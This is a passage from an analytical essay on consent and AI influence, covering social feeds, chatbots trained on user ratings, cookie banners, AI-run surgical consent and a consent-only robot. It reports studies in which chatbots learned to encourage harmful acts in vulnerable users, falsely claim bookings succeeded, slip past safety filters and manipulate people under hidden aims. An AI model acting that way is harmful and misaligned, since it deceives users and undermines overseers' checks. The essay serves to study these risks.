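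Ruth's continued use of the platform is even weaker evidence of consent. She may stay because her friends are there, and the feed can affect whether she stays. In Gauthier's experiment, people who switched to the algorithm were 5.2 percentage points less likely to cut down their use of X than those who kept the chronological feed. If staying counted as consent, a platform could obtain consent to its influence by making the feed harder to stop using.

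Time spent is also a poor guide to how people feel about being changed. The new rankings that Stray and colleagues tested reduced the time people spent on Facebook and Reddit but increased time on X by about a third of a minute a day. One of the two rankings that reduced polarisation most added news from a range of credible sources, but its users reported worse experiences on the platforms. If changing someone's political feelings requires her consent, a platform would need it for these rankings too, even though many people would welcome a less polarised country.

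An active choice between feeds looks more like consent. In 2023, X users could choose a chronological or an algorithmic feed. But the algorithmic feed was the default, and 76% of Gauthier's participants were already using it, perhaps many of them without having considered the alternative. Even a user who deliberately chose it could not have known that it might make her views more conservative, since Gauthier and colleagues did not publish their results until 2026.

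On DeGrazia and Millum's account, her ignorance does not necessarily invalidate her consent if X was ignorant too, though X could hardly claim ignorance now. If X had run similar experiments and withheld the results, it would be like the osteopath in their example, who knew the treatment was unsafe and said nothing.

The influence of X's feed is harder for users to notice than a newspaper's, which weakens the objection that X needs no more consent than a newspaper needs to print an editorial. A newspaper prints the same editorial for everyone, and its readers usually know its politics, but X's users cannot easily see what the algorithm leaves out. Posts from news organisations appeared 58% less often in the algorithmic feed than in the chronological one, and someone scrolling through a full screen of other posts may never notice that they are missing. The objection is still a strong one against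 treating every effect of a feed as a wrong, because newspapers also change people's opinions, and X's users decided for themselves which activists to follow and may have found their arguments convincing.

If choosing a feed is to count as consent, Ruth should also be able to withdraw it. She can switch back to the chronological tab, but she will still be following the accounts she found through the algorithm. To give her back her old feed, X would have to list those accounts and offer to remove them. Removing them would not restore her old opinions about Ukraine, which she might no longer want.

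## Chatbots trained on the approval of the people they influence

Recommender systems mostly use clicks to guess what people want, but a chatbot's developer can ask them. ChatGPT and Claude let users give a thumbs-up or a thumbs-down, and a thumbs-up looks much more like agreement than a click does. But if the developer trains the chatbot on these ratings, it learns to write whatever gets a thumbs-up, which it can do by helping the user or by changing what she thinks.

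OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how the company trains ChatGPT. The model writes replies to a prompt, several reward signals score them, and OpenAI adjusts the model to make high-scoring replies more likely. The signals include whether a reply is correct, whether it is safe and whether users like it. Developers have usually paid annotators to judge replies. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) explain that ordinary users' ratings are tempting because they are free and help a developer tailor the chatbot to each person, and because satisfied users are good for business.

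However, a chatbot usually has no information about the annotator who will score its reply, but it may have a lot about a user who has just described her problems to it. Suppose 100 people ask a chatbot whether to go back to a drug they have given up. Ninety-eight of them approve only of honest advice. The other two are lonely and depend on the chatbot, and they approve only if it encourages them to go back to the drug. Honest advice for everyone gets 98 thumbs-up, and encouragement for everyone gets 2. A chatbot that can tell the two groups apart and gives each group the answer it approves of gets all 100, so training on approval favours encouraging the two people most likely to come to harm.

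### Simulated users

Williams and colleagues tested whether training produces this result. They started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small open model that had already been through safety training. The model talked to users simulated by other language models, and the researchers trained it on the conversations these users rated best and worst. They repeated this until the ratings stopped rising. The table shows what the chatbot learned in each of four settings.

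| Setting | What the simulated user wanted | What the chatbot learned to do |
|---|---|---|
| Therapy | Support for doing something harmful, such as taking drugs or stealing | Encourage it, sometimes with practical tips |
| Booking | A ticket, although the booking tool always failed | Claim that the booking had gone through, or talk the user out of the trip |
| Advice | Help deciding whether to try something harmful for the first time | Leave out the risks |
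| Politics | Agreement | Agree strongly, however extreme the opinion |

The original model had behaved well in nearly all of these conversations, apart from some in the advice setting. The harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds of training.

In the advice setting, the chatbot could earn later approval by changing what the user did. Simulated users who went through with the harmful act enjoyed it and could then rate the rest of the conversation more highly, so the chatbot did best by getting them to do it. Williams and colleagues admit this set-up is unrealistic, but argue that it would be enough for a few real users to respond this way.

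They tested this argument in the therapy setting by making only some users easy to influence. Even when these were just 2% of users, the chatbot learned to encourage their harmful plans while giving everyone else sensible advice. It could recognise them from background descriptions that implied they were gullible or too dependent on the chatbot. The effect persisted when the descriptions did not mention gullibility.

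All the users were simulated, and the researchers decided what they would approve of. The experiment therefore shows what training can do if some people reward harmful replies, but not how many people would reward them.

### Safeguards that the training got round

Williams and colleagues first tried mixing ordinary safety training into every round. This did little to reduce the harmful behaviour in the therapy setting, even when safety examples made up as much as three-quarters of the data. The chatbot did score better on standard tests for toxicity and sycophancy (the tendency to tell people what they want to hear), so a developer who relied on those tests might have thought the safeguard had worked.

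The tests were not much use without the safeguard either. When only 2% of users were easy to influence, the harmful chatbot scored about the same as the original model, presumably because nothing in the tests resembled those users.

The second safeguard was a separate language model that read the conversations and removed harmful ones before training. This often helped, but none of the filter's four versions was clearly best. In the booking setting, the chatbot stopped lying about tickets but learned instead to steer users away from booking, which is harder to detect.

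The researchers also had one of the trained chatbots write out its reasoning before it replied. It almost always justified harmful replies as good for the user, and quite often it proposed to deceive her for her own benefit. Such written reasoning may not reflect how a model arrives at its reply. A consent constraint is meant to rule out overriding people for their own good, but it would have done little here because the users who received the harmful encouragement wanted it.

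### An update that users liked

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model. The new version flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI began to withdraw it on 28 April.

The update had added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI's early assessment was that this and several other changes had together weakened the main signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. Because OpenAI made the changes at the same time, the episode cannot show how much the ratings contributed.

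OpenAI also relied on users' approval when it decided to release the update. It had tried the new version on a small number of users, who seemed to like it. Some of its expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy to weigh against the good results, and it released the update. The trial was poorly suited to catching sycophancy because it measured much the same approval that the model had just been trained to get.

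OpenAI was monitoring user feedback, among other signals, when it recognised the problem two days after the release. So people can notice when a chatbot flatters them too much, at least if the change is sudden and crude. They would probably be slower to notice a gradual change. OpenAI had not announced this update in advance because it expected the effects to be subtle.

OpenAI promised to let concerns about a model's behaviour block a release even when trial users were happy. In an earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, it said that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and would give heavy weight to long-term satisfaction. The first promise is more reassuring, because users can be very satisfied in the long term with a system that has influenced them badly, as Bob was with the one that turned him into a conspiracy theorist.

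### Whether ratings reveal influence

*Who's in Charge?*, whose authors include researchers at Claude's developer, Anthropic, examines 1.5 million real conversations with Claude from one week in December 2025. The researchers used Claude models to look for three risks: that a conversation could distort the user's beliefs, that she was handing her value judgements over to the chatbot, and that she was letting it make personal decisions or write personal messages for her.

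Severe cases were rare. The most common kind, distorted beliefs, appeared in 0.076% of conversations, or about one in 1,300. At that rate, a chatbot with 100 million conversations a day would have about 76,000 such cases each day. Moderate or severe risks of any kind appeared in about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, but in fewer than 1% of those about software development.

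The researchers then examined more than 500,000 conversations that users had chosen to rate. Those with a moderate or severe risk of any of the three kinds got a thumbs-up more often than average. Ratings were also above average where users seemed to have actually adopted a false belief, but well below average where users had acted on the chatbot's words against their own values, often because they regretted it. Some had sent a partner or relative a message that Claude had drafted, then said things like "it wasn't me". If Ruth let her assistant write to her friends, she might rate it highly until one of its messages went wrong.

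People who rate conversations may not be typical users, and nobody knows how the same users would have rated a less directive reply. Users may also like being told what to do. Most of those who received moral verdicts or ready-made messages had asked for them, and the researchers accept that deferring to an adviser is not always a loss of control. But someone who asks a chatbot whether her boyfriend is a narcissist has not agreed to let it settle the question after hearing only her side.

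Developers can filter ratings before they train on them. Anthropic scores the chatbot's replies with a *preference model*, a second model trained to predict which replies people will prefer. The researchers wrote 360 prompts to invite disempowering replies, had Claude write 32 replies to each, and used the preference model to select among them. The selected replies were disempowering about as often as the replies in general. So this model did not favor such replies, as users apparently did, but it did not select against them either.

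An experiment can test more directly whether people recognise influence, because the researchers know what the chatbot is meant to do. In *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation*, Sabour, Liu and colleagues (2025) gave 233 people hypothetical decisions about either money or emotional problems. Each decision had one good option and three harmful ones, which in the emotional scenarios were withdrawing, venting and blaming oneself. Participants rated the options, discussed them with one of three AI assistants and rated them again. One assistant was meant to help, another had instructions to push a harmful option covertly, and the third had the same instructions plus a list of established psychological tactics.

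| | Helpful assistant | Hidden aim | Hidden aim and tactics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Switched to a harmful option, money | 28.3% | 61.4% | 59.6% |
| Switched to a harmful option, emotional | 12.8% | 42.3% | 41.5% |
| Found the assistant helpful, money | 97.5% | 86.8% | 78.9% |
| Found the assistant helpful, emotional | 87.1% | 86.4% | 75.6% |

The paper's summary gives slightly different figures for money, including 35.8% for the helpful assistant, but the gap is large either way. The list of tactics made little difference to people's decisions, so an assistant with a hidden aim could apparently find effective tactics on its own.

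Sabour and colleagues conclude that participants found all three assistants about equally helpful. That matches the results for emotional decisions with the second assistant, but people were noticeably less positive about the third, and 28.9% of those who discussed money with it mentioned signs of an ulterior motive. Ratings therefore carry some information about manipulation, but if a developer had trained on them, most conversations with the manipulative assistants would have counted as successes.

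These assistants manipulated people because the researchers told them to, and nobody lost any money. The experiment shows that people can approve of an assistant that works against them, but not that training on approval produces such an assistant.

### The campaign to keep GPT-4o

OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 7 August 2025, when it introduced GPT-5. Many users protested, and OpenAI brought the model back as an option within days. OpenAI (2026) announced in January that it would remove GPT-4o again on 13 February. It said that newer models now had more of the warmth people had missed, and that only 0.1% of users still chose GPT-4o each day. These users had chosen it deliberately, since it was no longer the default.

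They responded with a campaign under the hashtag #keep4o. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *Panicked about losing GPT-4o, some ChatGPT users are building DIY versions*, reported on others who tried to recreate the model themselves. The Chinese technology news outlet 量子位 reported in *下架8个月，GPT-4o的拯救行动居然还在继续* (2026) that the campaign was still active in October. By then, one long-standing supporter was asking OpenAI to publish the model's weights, the numbers that make it work, so that it could remain available without the company. Developers could still use GPT-4o in their own software, but Digital Matters' *The GPT-4o Shutdown Is January 14* (2026) reports that this access will end in January 2027.

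Two studies looked at what the campaigners said. *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (Lai, 2026) examined 1,482 posts from the first removal. About 27% expressed attachment to the model as a companion and 13% described depending on it for work or other tasks. Some users objected mainly to losing the choice. One wrote, "I want to be able to pick who I talk to." *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (Wu, 2026) used a language model to sort 61,846 posts from August 2025 to March 2026. Among posts that gave a reason for keeping GPT-4o, 37% mentioned trust, emotional support or an ongoing relationship, 29% appealed to users' rights and 28% said nothing else could replace it.

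Both samples consist of people who used the campaign's hashtag, so they provide little evidence about users who were indifferent or relieved. A fairly small group wrote most of the posts. The posts in Lai's sample came from 381 accounts, and those in Wu's came from 6,270.

### How much the users' wishes should count

The case for doubting these wishes starts with how OpenAI trained the model. *Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026) reports one researcher's warning that a model optimised for emotional attunement can lead its users to oppose its removal. This could happen without the model planning to protect itself. If training favours whatever people approve of, some users will probably become attached to the resulting model and try to keep it.

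Campaigners called the newer models cold and robotic. They may be right, but someone used to constant agreement might also find an honest friend cold.

On the other hand, almost everyone's attachments come from being influenced by the thing they are attached to. People love their friends partly because their friends have been kind to them, and few people think this makes the love worthless. Many campaigners also had practical reasons, such as having built their work around the model's behaviour. And it would be awkward for OpenAI to dismiss its users' judgement because of an attachment that its own product had encouraged. A company could use that argument to ignore almost any complaint from its most loyal customers.

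The removal was also a rough version of the test Meier and D'Sa propose for patients with brain stimulators, which is to ask again with the influence switched off. Some users still wanted GPT-4o eight months after it left ChatGPT. This is better evidence than praise from people who talked to it every day, but it is still weak. Wu found that posting gradually declined after February, and people who had stopped caring would not have posted to say so. The influence was also not completely off, since the supporter who asked for the weights had used GPT-4o for a live video conversation two days earlier.

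The wishes of people who wanted GPT-4o are weak evidence that it was good for them, for the same reason that Ruth's delight with her assistant is weak evidence. But their wishes are a good reason to remove the model carefully, because losing it hurts no less if training produced the attachment. Similarly, a doctor who has made a patient dependent on a sedative should still taper the dose, even though the drug caused the craving.

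Some of the complaints do not depend on attachment. *#keep4o COMMUNITY PRESS RELEASE* (2026) accuses OpenAI of breaking promises about how long the model would last and of failing to give "plenty of notice". OpenAI gave about two weeks. If it had promised more, it wronged its users regardless of how they came to like the model. Without such a promise, a consent constraint would probably not let them veto the model's retirement, because a company does not usually violate anyone's rights when it stops offering a product.

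In September 2025, OpenAI had overridden users' choices in a way that is harder to judge. Wu describes how ChatGPT could switch models in the middle of a conversation about a sensitive or emotional subject, whichever model the user had picked. This may have protected some people when they were easiest to influence, but campaigners resented it as interference. OpenAI had announced the possibility earlier that month, but its defence would have been stronger if it had also asked each user beforehand, when she was calm, whether she wanted the protection.

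Publishing the weights would give the campaigners what they want and end OpenAI's commercial interest in their attachment. A fixed copy would also stop learning from their ratings. But it would keep whatever it had already learned about pleasing people, and OpenAI could no longer withdraw or correct it as it did in April 2025.

### Warnings during the conversation

If people cannot easily tell when a chatbot is manipulating them, warning them might help. Smith, Eslami and colleagues (2026), in *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster*, tested this on 488 people in the United States. Each participant chose a topic they were relatively unsure about and asked a chatbot for advice. The chatbot had secret instructions to steer them towards a harmful aim, such as making high-risk decisions if they asked about managing money. Smith and colleagues adapted the chatbot from an earlier 2026 experiment by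 Jocelyn Shen and colleagues, in which chatbots with such hidden aims measurably changed people's beliefs.

About half the participants saw warnings. After the third reply, they saw a notice that the chatbot could be manipulative. From then on, a label appeared under any reply that used emotional, cognitive or social pressure. They could click on the reply to see the manipulative phrase highlighted and read an explanation of the tactic and the hidden aim it might serve.

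Participants rated how true they thought a statement was, from 0 to 100, before and after a conversation in which the chatbot tried to raise that rating. The average rose by 15.3 points without warnings (from about 37 to 53) and by 3.3 points with them (from about 36 to 39). Participants' confidence in their answers rose by about 11 points in both groups, so those who weren't warned felt no less sure of their answers, even though their ratings had changed more.

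The warnings lowered people's trust in the chatbot's intentions more than their willingness to act on its advice. Participants who saw warnings carried on without resisting in 40.5% of their messages. They challenged the chatbot's arguments in 28.4% and its motives in only 4.6%. Smith and colleagues worry that an interface like this could make people feel safe enough to stay in a conversation they should leave.

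The experiment measured beliefs right after one conversation, but people often learn to ignore warnings they see every day. It also had no honest chatbot for comparison, so it could not show how often a warning system would flag good advice and make people distrust advice they needed.

The biggest obstacle is that the warnings were accurate only because the chatbot helped write them. Before each reply, it recorded its hidden aim and the tactic it would use, and the interface displayed this plan. When two of the researchers tried to identify the tactics from the text of 100 replies, they agreed only moderately (kappa between 0.35 and 0.49). A language model given the same task barely agreed with them (kappa of at most 0.11).

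A chatbot that learned manipulative habits from users' ratings would have no such plan to reveal. The developer could look for signs of manipulation in its written reasoning, but the chatbot that Williams and colleagues trained usually described its harmful replies as good for the user. A warning system that relied on this reasoning would often have missed the harm.

Warnings could also fail if the developer kept training on approval. Smith's participants thought less of the chatbot and its advice when they saw its tactics labelled, so labelled replies would probably get lower ratings. If the developer of Ruth's assistant added labels but kept training it on her ratings, the assistant could earn higher ratings by using forms of pressure that the labels missed, much as the booking chatbot learned to get past its judge.

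## Consent banners and consent conversations run by AI

Even an assistant with no hidden aim has to choose how to ask for consent, and its choice can change the answer. Researchers have measured this effect in medical decisions and in website banners that ask visitors to accept tracking cookies. Some are now testing AI systems that hold the whole consent conversation with a patient, and such a system makes many more choices about how to ask than a banner's designer does.

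### Lives saved and lives lost

McNeil and colleagues (1982), in *On the elicitation of preferences for alternative therapies*, asked 238 patients, 491 graduate students and 424 physicians to imagine they had lung cancer and to choose between surgery and radiation. Some read that of 100 people having surgery, 90 survive the treatment, 68 are alive after one year and 34 after five. With radiation, the numbers are 100, 77 and 22. Others read the same results as deaths, with 10 of the surgical patients dying during treatment, 32 dead by one year and 66 by five. People who read about survival chose surgery more often than those who read about deaths, and this was true of the physicians too.

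Macchi and Zulato (2021), in *Numbers do not add up!*, repeated the experiment with Italian students and found a much larger gap. But they suspected that many people misread the mortality version by adding up its three numbers, which gives 108 deaths among 100 surgical patients. Some participants complained about this. So they wrote a clearer version, in which 10 patients die during treatment, "22 more" by one year and "34 more" by five. The table shows the percentage of people who chose surgery.

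| | Survival wording | Mortality wording |
|---|---|---|
| McNeil and colleagues | 75% | 58% |
| Macchi and Zulato, original wording, first study | 81.3% | 20.0% |
| Macchi and Zulato, original wording, second study | 64.4% | 22.2% |
| Macchi and Zulato, clearer wording | 73.3% | 71.1% |

If a patient's answer depends on which version she reads, it is hard to tell which answer is really hers. That question doesn't need settling here, because she gives the same answer to both versions when the wording is clearer.

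Clear wording doesn't always remove the effect, though. A 2026 replication of DeKay and Dou's *Risky-Choice Framing Effects Result Partly From Mismatched Option Descriptions in Gains and Losses* (2024) tested 1,697 people and found that describing outcomes as gains or losses still shifted their choices when the options were completely described. Faulty addition also can't explain the different responses to the two angioplasty videos, because each video gave only one figure for complications.

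### Cookie banners

Utz, Degeling and colleagues (2019), in *(Un)informed Consent*, varied the cookie notice on a German shopping website and recorded what 82,890 visitors did. Some notices had a tick-box for each purpose or each outside company. When the boxes were already ticked, about 30% of visitors on phones and 10% of those on computers accepted everything, compared with fewer than 0.1% when the boxes were empty. Most people ignored the notice or submitted it unchanged.

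The notice's position also affected how many visitors responded. A bar at the top of the screen drew responses from 2.9% of visitors, and a box at the bottom left drew responses from 37.1%, perhaps because the box covered the text they were trying to read. In a follow-up survey, 44 of the 61 people who had clicked on a notice said they did so because it annoyed them, and 16 thought the site would not work otherwise.

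Utz and colleagues did not ask visitors for permission to study them, because they expected most people to ignore the request and wanted unbiased results. They told visitors about the study after 30 seconds.

Design affects decisions about buying things as well as choices about cookies, which a visitor who wants to read a product review may not care much about. Luguri and Strahilevitz (2021), in *Shining a Light on Dark Patterns*, studied interfaces whose designers knowingly confuse or manipulate users, or make it hard for them to express what they want. They offered people a data protection and identity theft plan. In slides for California's privacy agency, Strahilevitz (2022) reports that 11% accepted a plain offer, 26% a mildly manipulative one, and 42% an aggressive one. Counting people who quit the experiment as refusals lowers the last two figures to 25% and 37%, so aggressive designs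 may drive some customers away but still win far more agreements.

*Privacy Policies and Consent Management Platforms* (2024) examines records from a company that supplies banners to websites. In Europe, once visitors could refuse with a single click, including by closing the banner with an "X", more than 70% refused. Elsewhere, the banner had neither the "X" nor a refuse button, and about 10% refused. To reduce refusals in Europe, the company then stopped blurring the page behind the banner and moved the banner to the bottom of the screen. Refusals fell to 55%. Without needing to lie, the company used the refusal rate to adjust its request, much as an AI assistant would if its designers made consent a goal.

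In a newer experiment, *Designing Consent* (Lin, 2026), American volunteers installed a browser extension that showed them randomly chosen banners on thousands of websites. Hiding the option to refuse behind an extra click cut refusals by 17.8 percentage points on websites the volunteers were told to visit, and by 9.4 points during their ordinary browsing. Changing the order or colour of the buttons had little effect. *SoK* (2023), a survey of earlier studies, also reports that removing the refuse button from the first screen raises consent by 20 to 30 points, while many changes to the text make no significant difference.

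Even a fair banner may not reveal what people want. When Lin's banner showed every option equally, more than 60% accepted all cookies, whereas most of the European visitors refused them. Americans may care less about cookies. Another reason is that many people just want the banner to go away, so the refusal rate depends on how the website treats closing it. Among Lin's participants, 52.2% thought that closing a banner rejected cookies, although most American websites treat it as acceptance. People who close a banner on such a website with that belief have not consented, even on DeGrazia and Millum's undemanding view, because they don't know that they are giving permission.

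Earlier consent requests can also influence how people answer a later, fair one. *The Effect of Design Patterns on (Present and Future) Cookie Consent Decisions* (Bielova, Litvine and colleagues, 2024) tested six banners on 3,947 people in France. The design people saw first affected what they chose shortly afterwards on a neutral banner. A regulator who inspected only the neutral banner would miss this influence.

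### What data protection law requires

The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) took effect in May 2018, before most of these experiments. It requires consent to be "freely given, specific, informed and unambiguous" and given by a clear affirmative act. Leaving a pre-ticked box ticked hardly qualifies as such an act. The regulation also treats consent as doubtful when there is a clear imbalance of power, for example between a citizen and a public authority. Pistilli and Trevelin (2025) note in *Can AI be Consentful?* that the GDPR also requires consent to be as easy to withdraw as to give.

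These phrases gave website owners a lot of leeway, and national regulators have since clarified some details. Under France's guidelines, refusing must be as simple as accepting. Recent French decisions require banners to offer a way to refuse on the first screen, and the regulator has fined companies that made refusing harder. The first-screen requirement addresses the trick that had the largest effect in Lin's experiment, which was hiding the refuse option. But designers can still make "accept" the brighter button. According to a study cited in *Senseful Consense* (2026), 86% of the banners on leading German websites that let visitors refuse used visual cues to encourage acceptance.

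Lin's conclusion about defaults conflicts with the European approach. She estimates that if each website must keep asking separately, users are best off when closing the banner counts as acceptance, because most would accept anyway. That default may be more convenient, but the fact that most users would accept does not mean that each person who closes the banner has consented.

The rule about unequal power is the most relevant to AI assistants and the hardest to apply to them. Ruth can stop dealing with her assistant's developer more easily than with the tax office, but the developer may know when she tends to say yes, which the tax office probably doesn't.

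### An AI that asks for consent to surgery

*Consent-GPT* (Allen, Earp and colleagues, 2023) describes a hypothetical patient, Jane, who has decided with her doctor to have her fallopian tubes tied. She gets a mobile app instead of a short talk with a junior doctor. The app explains the operation, its risks and the alternatives, and answers her questions over the following weeks. Her doctor receives a transcript and briefly confirms her consent on the day of the operation.

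The argument for the app rests largely on how badly hospitals obtain consent now. Surgeons often leave the conversation to junior doctors. In one study of 281 trainees in obstetrics and gynaecology, nearly 90% had obtained consent without knowing enough about the risks. In another, 73.3% of Irish surgical interns had never had a supervisor present while obtaining consent. Patients may have the conversation on the morning of surgery, with little time to think. An AI would have more time and a more complete record. Allen and colleagues conclude that wherever hospitals are allowed to leave the task to junior doctors, an AI would probably do it better, and that hospitals might even be obliged to use one if the evidence were good enough.

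Allen and colleagues discuss objections about accuracy, trust, privacy, responsibility and patients who click through without reading, but they do not list the possibility that the AI will steer patients towards consenting. This possibility matters less for Jane because she has already chosen the operation in principle and her surgeon remains responsible for checking her consent. But the app is friendly, knows her history and is available whenever she starts to have doubts. These features make it helpful and would also help it to persuade her.

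In a sample conversation, Jane types that she isn't sure about the operation but doesn't want to upset her partner. The app replies that the decision should be primarily about her and suggests that she talk to her partner, her doctor or a counsellor, which is a good answer. A hospital that wanted fewer cancellations could instead have the app say, perhaps truthfully, that most patients feel nervous and are glad afterwards.

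Consent matters even more in medical research, because a trial exists to produce knowledge and may not benefit the people in it. Law professor Jennifer Bard's 2023 paper *AI's Ability to Manipulate Decision Making Requires a Moratorium on Its Use* called for a ban on using persuasive AI to obtain consent for biomedical research. Companies that run drug trials struggle to recruit enough people and can earn a great deal from an approved drug. An AI could present itself to one person as an eminent scientist and to another as a film star, or talk like someone the person trusts.

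Bard's strongest argument concerns oversight. In the United States, ethics boards must approve the materials that researchers show to potential participants, and they can't do this in advance if the AI composes something different for each person. Human recruiters also adapt what they say, and no board approves every sentence. But a recruiter talks to a few people a day and learns slowly what works, while software can have thousands of conversations and use what it learns from each one in the next.

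The two proposals can be compatible. Bard wants to ban AI that adapts in order to persuade, and a hospital could use Jane's app without persuading people in this way. But the hospital would have to show that the app does not steer people, which takes a different kind of evidence from showing that it explains things well.

### What the trials measured

*Enhancing Patients' Informed Consent Through AI* (Dababneh, Hébert and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 33 studies found by February 2025. Most tested whether language models answer medical questions accurately or write readable consent forms. Only five had an AI take part in obtaining consent, and a few of those were randomised trials.

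Their results favour the AI. In one comparison, patients who used the AI understood the risks of a procedure significantly better than those who had talked to a physician. In counselling before vasectomy, staff rated patients' understanding at 8.8 with the AI and 6.7 without it, and consultations took 7.7 minutes instead of 10.6. Patients awaiting a knee replacement were less anxious after AI-assisted consent, scoring 10.48 on an anxiety scale compared with 12.75. Patients with AI help were also more satisfied with their preparation for surgery, scoring 4.22 compared with 3.43.

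The vasectomy results are only just statistically significant, and staff scored patients' understanding, which they could have misjudged. Patients and staff also knew who was using the AI, which may have affected how they felt about it.

These results cover understanding, time, anxiety and satisfaction, but not whether the AI steered anyone. A patient could do well on all four measures after an AI had talked her into an operation. Someone who feels calm and well informed may be especially unlikely to suspect that the AI steered them. In the experiment by Sabour and colleagues, satisfaction was a poor guide to whether an assistant was manipulating people.

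To measure steering, researchers could give two groups the same medical facts through two versions of an AI, one of which has been told that the hospital would like more patients to agree. If more people in that group agreed, the difference would show how much the AI could influence them. It would be wrong to try this on patients facing real surgery, but researchers could ask participants to imagine having cancer, as McNeil did.

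The systems in the review date from early 2025 or before. Today's models probably explain operations better, and they may also be more persuasive.

A hospital probably can't make up for the missing evidence by asking patients whether they mind talking to an AI. In *Disclosure as Absolution in Medicine*, Spector-Bagdady and London (2025) argue that consent cannot make it acceptable to use a medical AI tool that lacks good evidence, because patients can't assess the tool. They are writing about tools used in care, but their argument seems at least as strong for an AI that asks for consent, since a patient who agrees to talk to it can't know how the conversation will affect her.

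### Agreeing now and choosing later

A person who consents to the use of her data exercises control over her own affairs, but she may also authorise systems that later narrow her choices. Pistilli and Trevelin call this the autonomy trap. If she shares her financial history, for example, a lender's algorithm may class her as a poor risk, so that she can no longer get a mortgage. If she lets a platform collect her data, she helps to train the system that decides what she sees and how the platform presents her to others.

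Many valid agreements, such as mortgages, narrow later choices. But a borrower can read the term and the monthly payment before signing, whereas a person who shares her data usually cannot tell what a company will infer from it. Pistilli and Trevelin mention the retailer Target, whose algorithm identified a teenager as pregnant from purchases such as vitamins and unscented products before her father knew.

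The right to withdraw is meant to help with this, but consent given in a second may be impossible to undo fully once a developer has trained a model on the data. The data still has some influence on the model's parameters after the developer deletes the original file, and retraining without it is expensive. France's regulator recommends that developers who still have their training data retrain periodically to honour withdrawal requests, unless the burden would be disproportionate. Pistilli and Trevelin doubt that this is practical.

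The problem is worse if the data concern how a person responds to requests. Suppose Ruth allows her assistant to learn from her past decisions so that it can serve her better. It may learn that she agrees more readily on Sunday evenings, or after it has mentioned her sister. Her first consent would then make every later one easier to obtain. She could have foreseen that the assistant would learn her taste in restaurants, but probably not that it would learn what makes her more likely to agree.

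### Safeguards and the evidence for them

Neutral wording has the best support. Macchi and Zulato removed a gap of about 42 points by changing how they stated the numbers, and the cookie experiments show that a visible refuse button can make a large difference. But Bielova's results suggest that a neutral request does not undo the influence of earlier ones, and an AI conversation has no single wording to correct. A hospital could script the parts most likely to sway people, such as how the AI states each risk and asks the final question, and have an ethics board approve them. The AI would be free to answer whatever else the patient asks, but those unscripted answers would still give a determined persuader a lot of room to influence the patient.

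The case for separating the adviser from whoever benefits rests mostly on evidence of what happens when they are not separated. The banner company changed its design when too many people refused, and Sabour's assistants moved people towards harmful choices when given a hidden aim. The trials above did not compare a hospital's own AI with one run by somebody else, but English law already relies on independent advice when wives guarantee their husbands' debts.

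Research on cookie consent is the closest thing to a test of whether people answer more freely when the company that wants their consent isn't the one asking. Lin estimates that letting people make one choice in their browser, instead of answering every website, would be worth $3.70 a week to each user, even compared with the best banner. However, most of the estimated gain is time saved, so it doesn't show that people answer more freely.

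Checks of understanding can catch ordinary confusion. When Macchi and Zulato asked people who had read the original mortality wording whether the numbers were correct, 51.8% said no, compared with about 11% of those who read clearer wording. A doctor who got that reply would know to explain again. Allen and colleagues suggest building attention checks and follow-up questions into the AI, but offer no evidence that these would improve people's decisions.

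No such check would have caught Jane's problem, because she could answer every question about the operation correctly and still be having it to keep her partner happy. The transcript might help her more than a quiz if her surgeon reads it before the day of the operation, because it includes the message where she gave that reason.

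## A robot that acts only on informed consent

Jane's app asks for consent because a hospital requires it to. Abram Demski, an AI alignment researcher, has imagined a household robot that would do nothing without consent. The robot stays idle until it is confident that its owner wants a particular thing done and understands what will happen if the robot does it.

Demski offers this as an alternative to *value learning*, in which an AI system works out what people value and then does whatever best promotes it. He illustrates the difference with a golem that hates every moment of its life but cannot admit this to itself, and sincerely believes it wants to go on living. A value learner that recognized the mistake might conclude that it should kill the golem. A helper that respected the golem's autonomy would leave it alive, and might talk to it about what it wants, but would not try to persuade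 it to want death.

### The instruction booklet

Suppose Ruth buys one of these robots. It needs no further permission to sit in her living room, because she put it there. It also watches her, because it has no other way to infer her consent. Demski accepts that watching may itself violate informed consent. The robot starts by assuming that Ruth read the prominent warnings on the box. If it infers that she does not understand that it is watching, it may switch itself off.

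The robot does nothing else until it is confident that its user has read the instruction booklet. The booklet advises her to begin by telling the robot that she consents to discuss the meaning of her commands. Until she does, the robot may not ask what she meant or warn her about consequences she has overlooked, so it will often ignore a command without explaining why. She can use a second phrase to invite it to discuss how they might work together. During that conversation, the robot may ask what she likes and where she struggles, and suggest ways to help.

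Even then, the robot must not pry. Questions designed to extract as much as possible about Ruth's difficulties might make it far more useful to her, but what she said would not lead her to expect them. Demski thinks that even asking whether a topic is all right to discuss could be unwelcome, in which case the robot has to wait for her to raise it. It also has to be careful about what it infers from things she reveals by accident.

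This is a fairly good answer to the regress, in which an assistant needs permission to ask for permission. Ruth speaks first, after reading a text that can be the same for every buyer, so the robot hasn't chosen any words to get her first yes. But the proposal reminded one reader of cookie notices and user agreements, which almost nobody reads. The robot is supposed to wait until Ruth has actually read the booklet. Its manufacturer would be tempted to let it act sooner, since customers will return a robot that sits idle.

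### Inferred and explicit consent

Ruth does not have to approve each action in words. If the robot knows that she takes cream in her coffee, it can add the cream without asking. Demski thinks a strict requirement of explicit consent would force her to approve every movement of the robot's arm, and that a glance might be enough in the right context. The robot also should not infer that Ruth consents if someone forces her to say yes.

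Explicit consent is useful mainly because it reduces the risk of misunderstanding. Demski would therefore have the robot require more confidence that a person consents when a decision is more important, so in practice it would need explicit consent for anything serious. The robot would then have to judge which decisions are important, which he admits could create safety problems.

Singh (2022), in *Consent as a Foundation for Responsible Autonomy*, proposes a stricter scheme for software agents, with three kinds of test. The objective test requires the person to consent freely and in a form that others can observe. The subjective test requires that when she consents, she is mentally fit, pays attention and means it, and that her relevant beliefs are true and complete. The practical test requires that no rule forbids the consent and that the party who obtained it did not mislead or dominate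 her.

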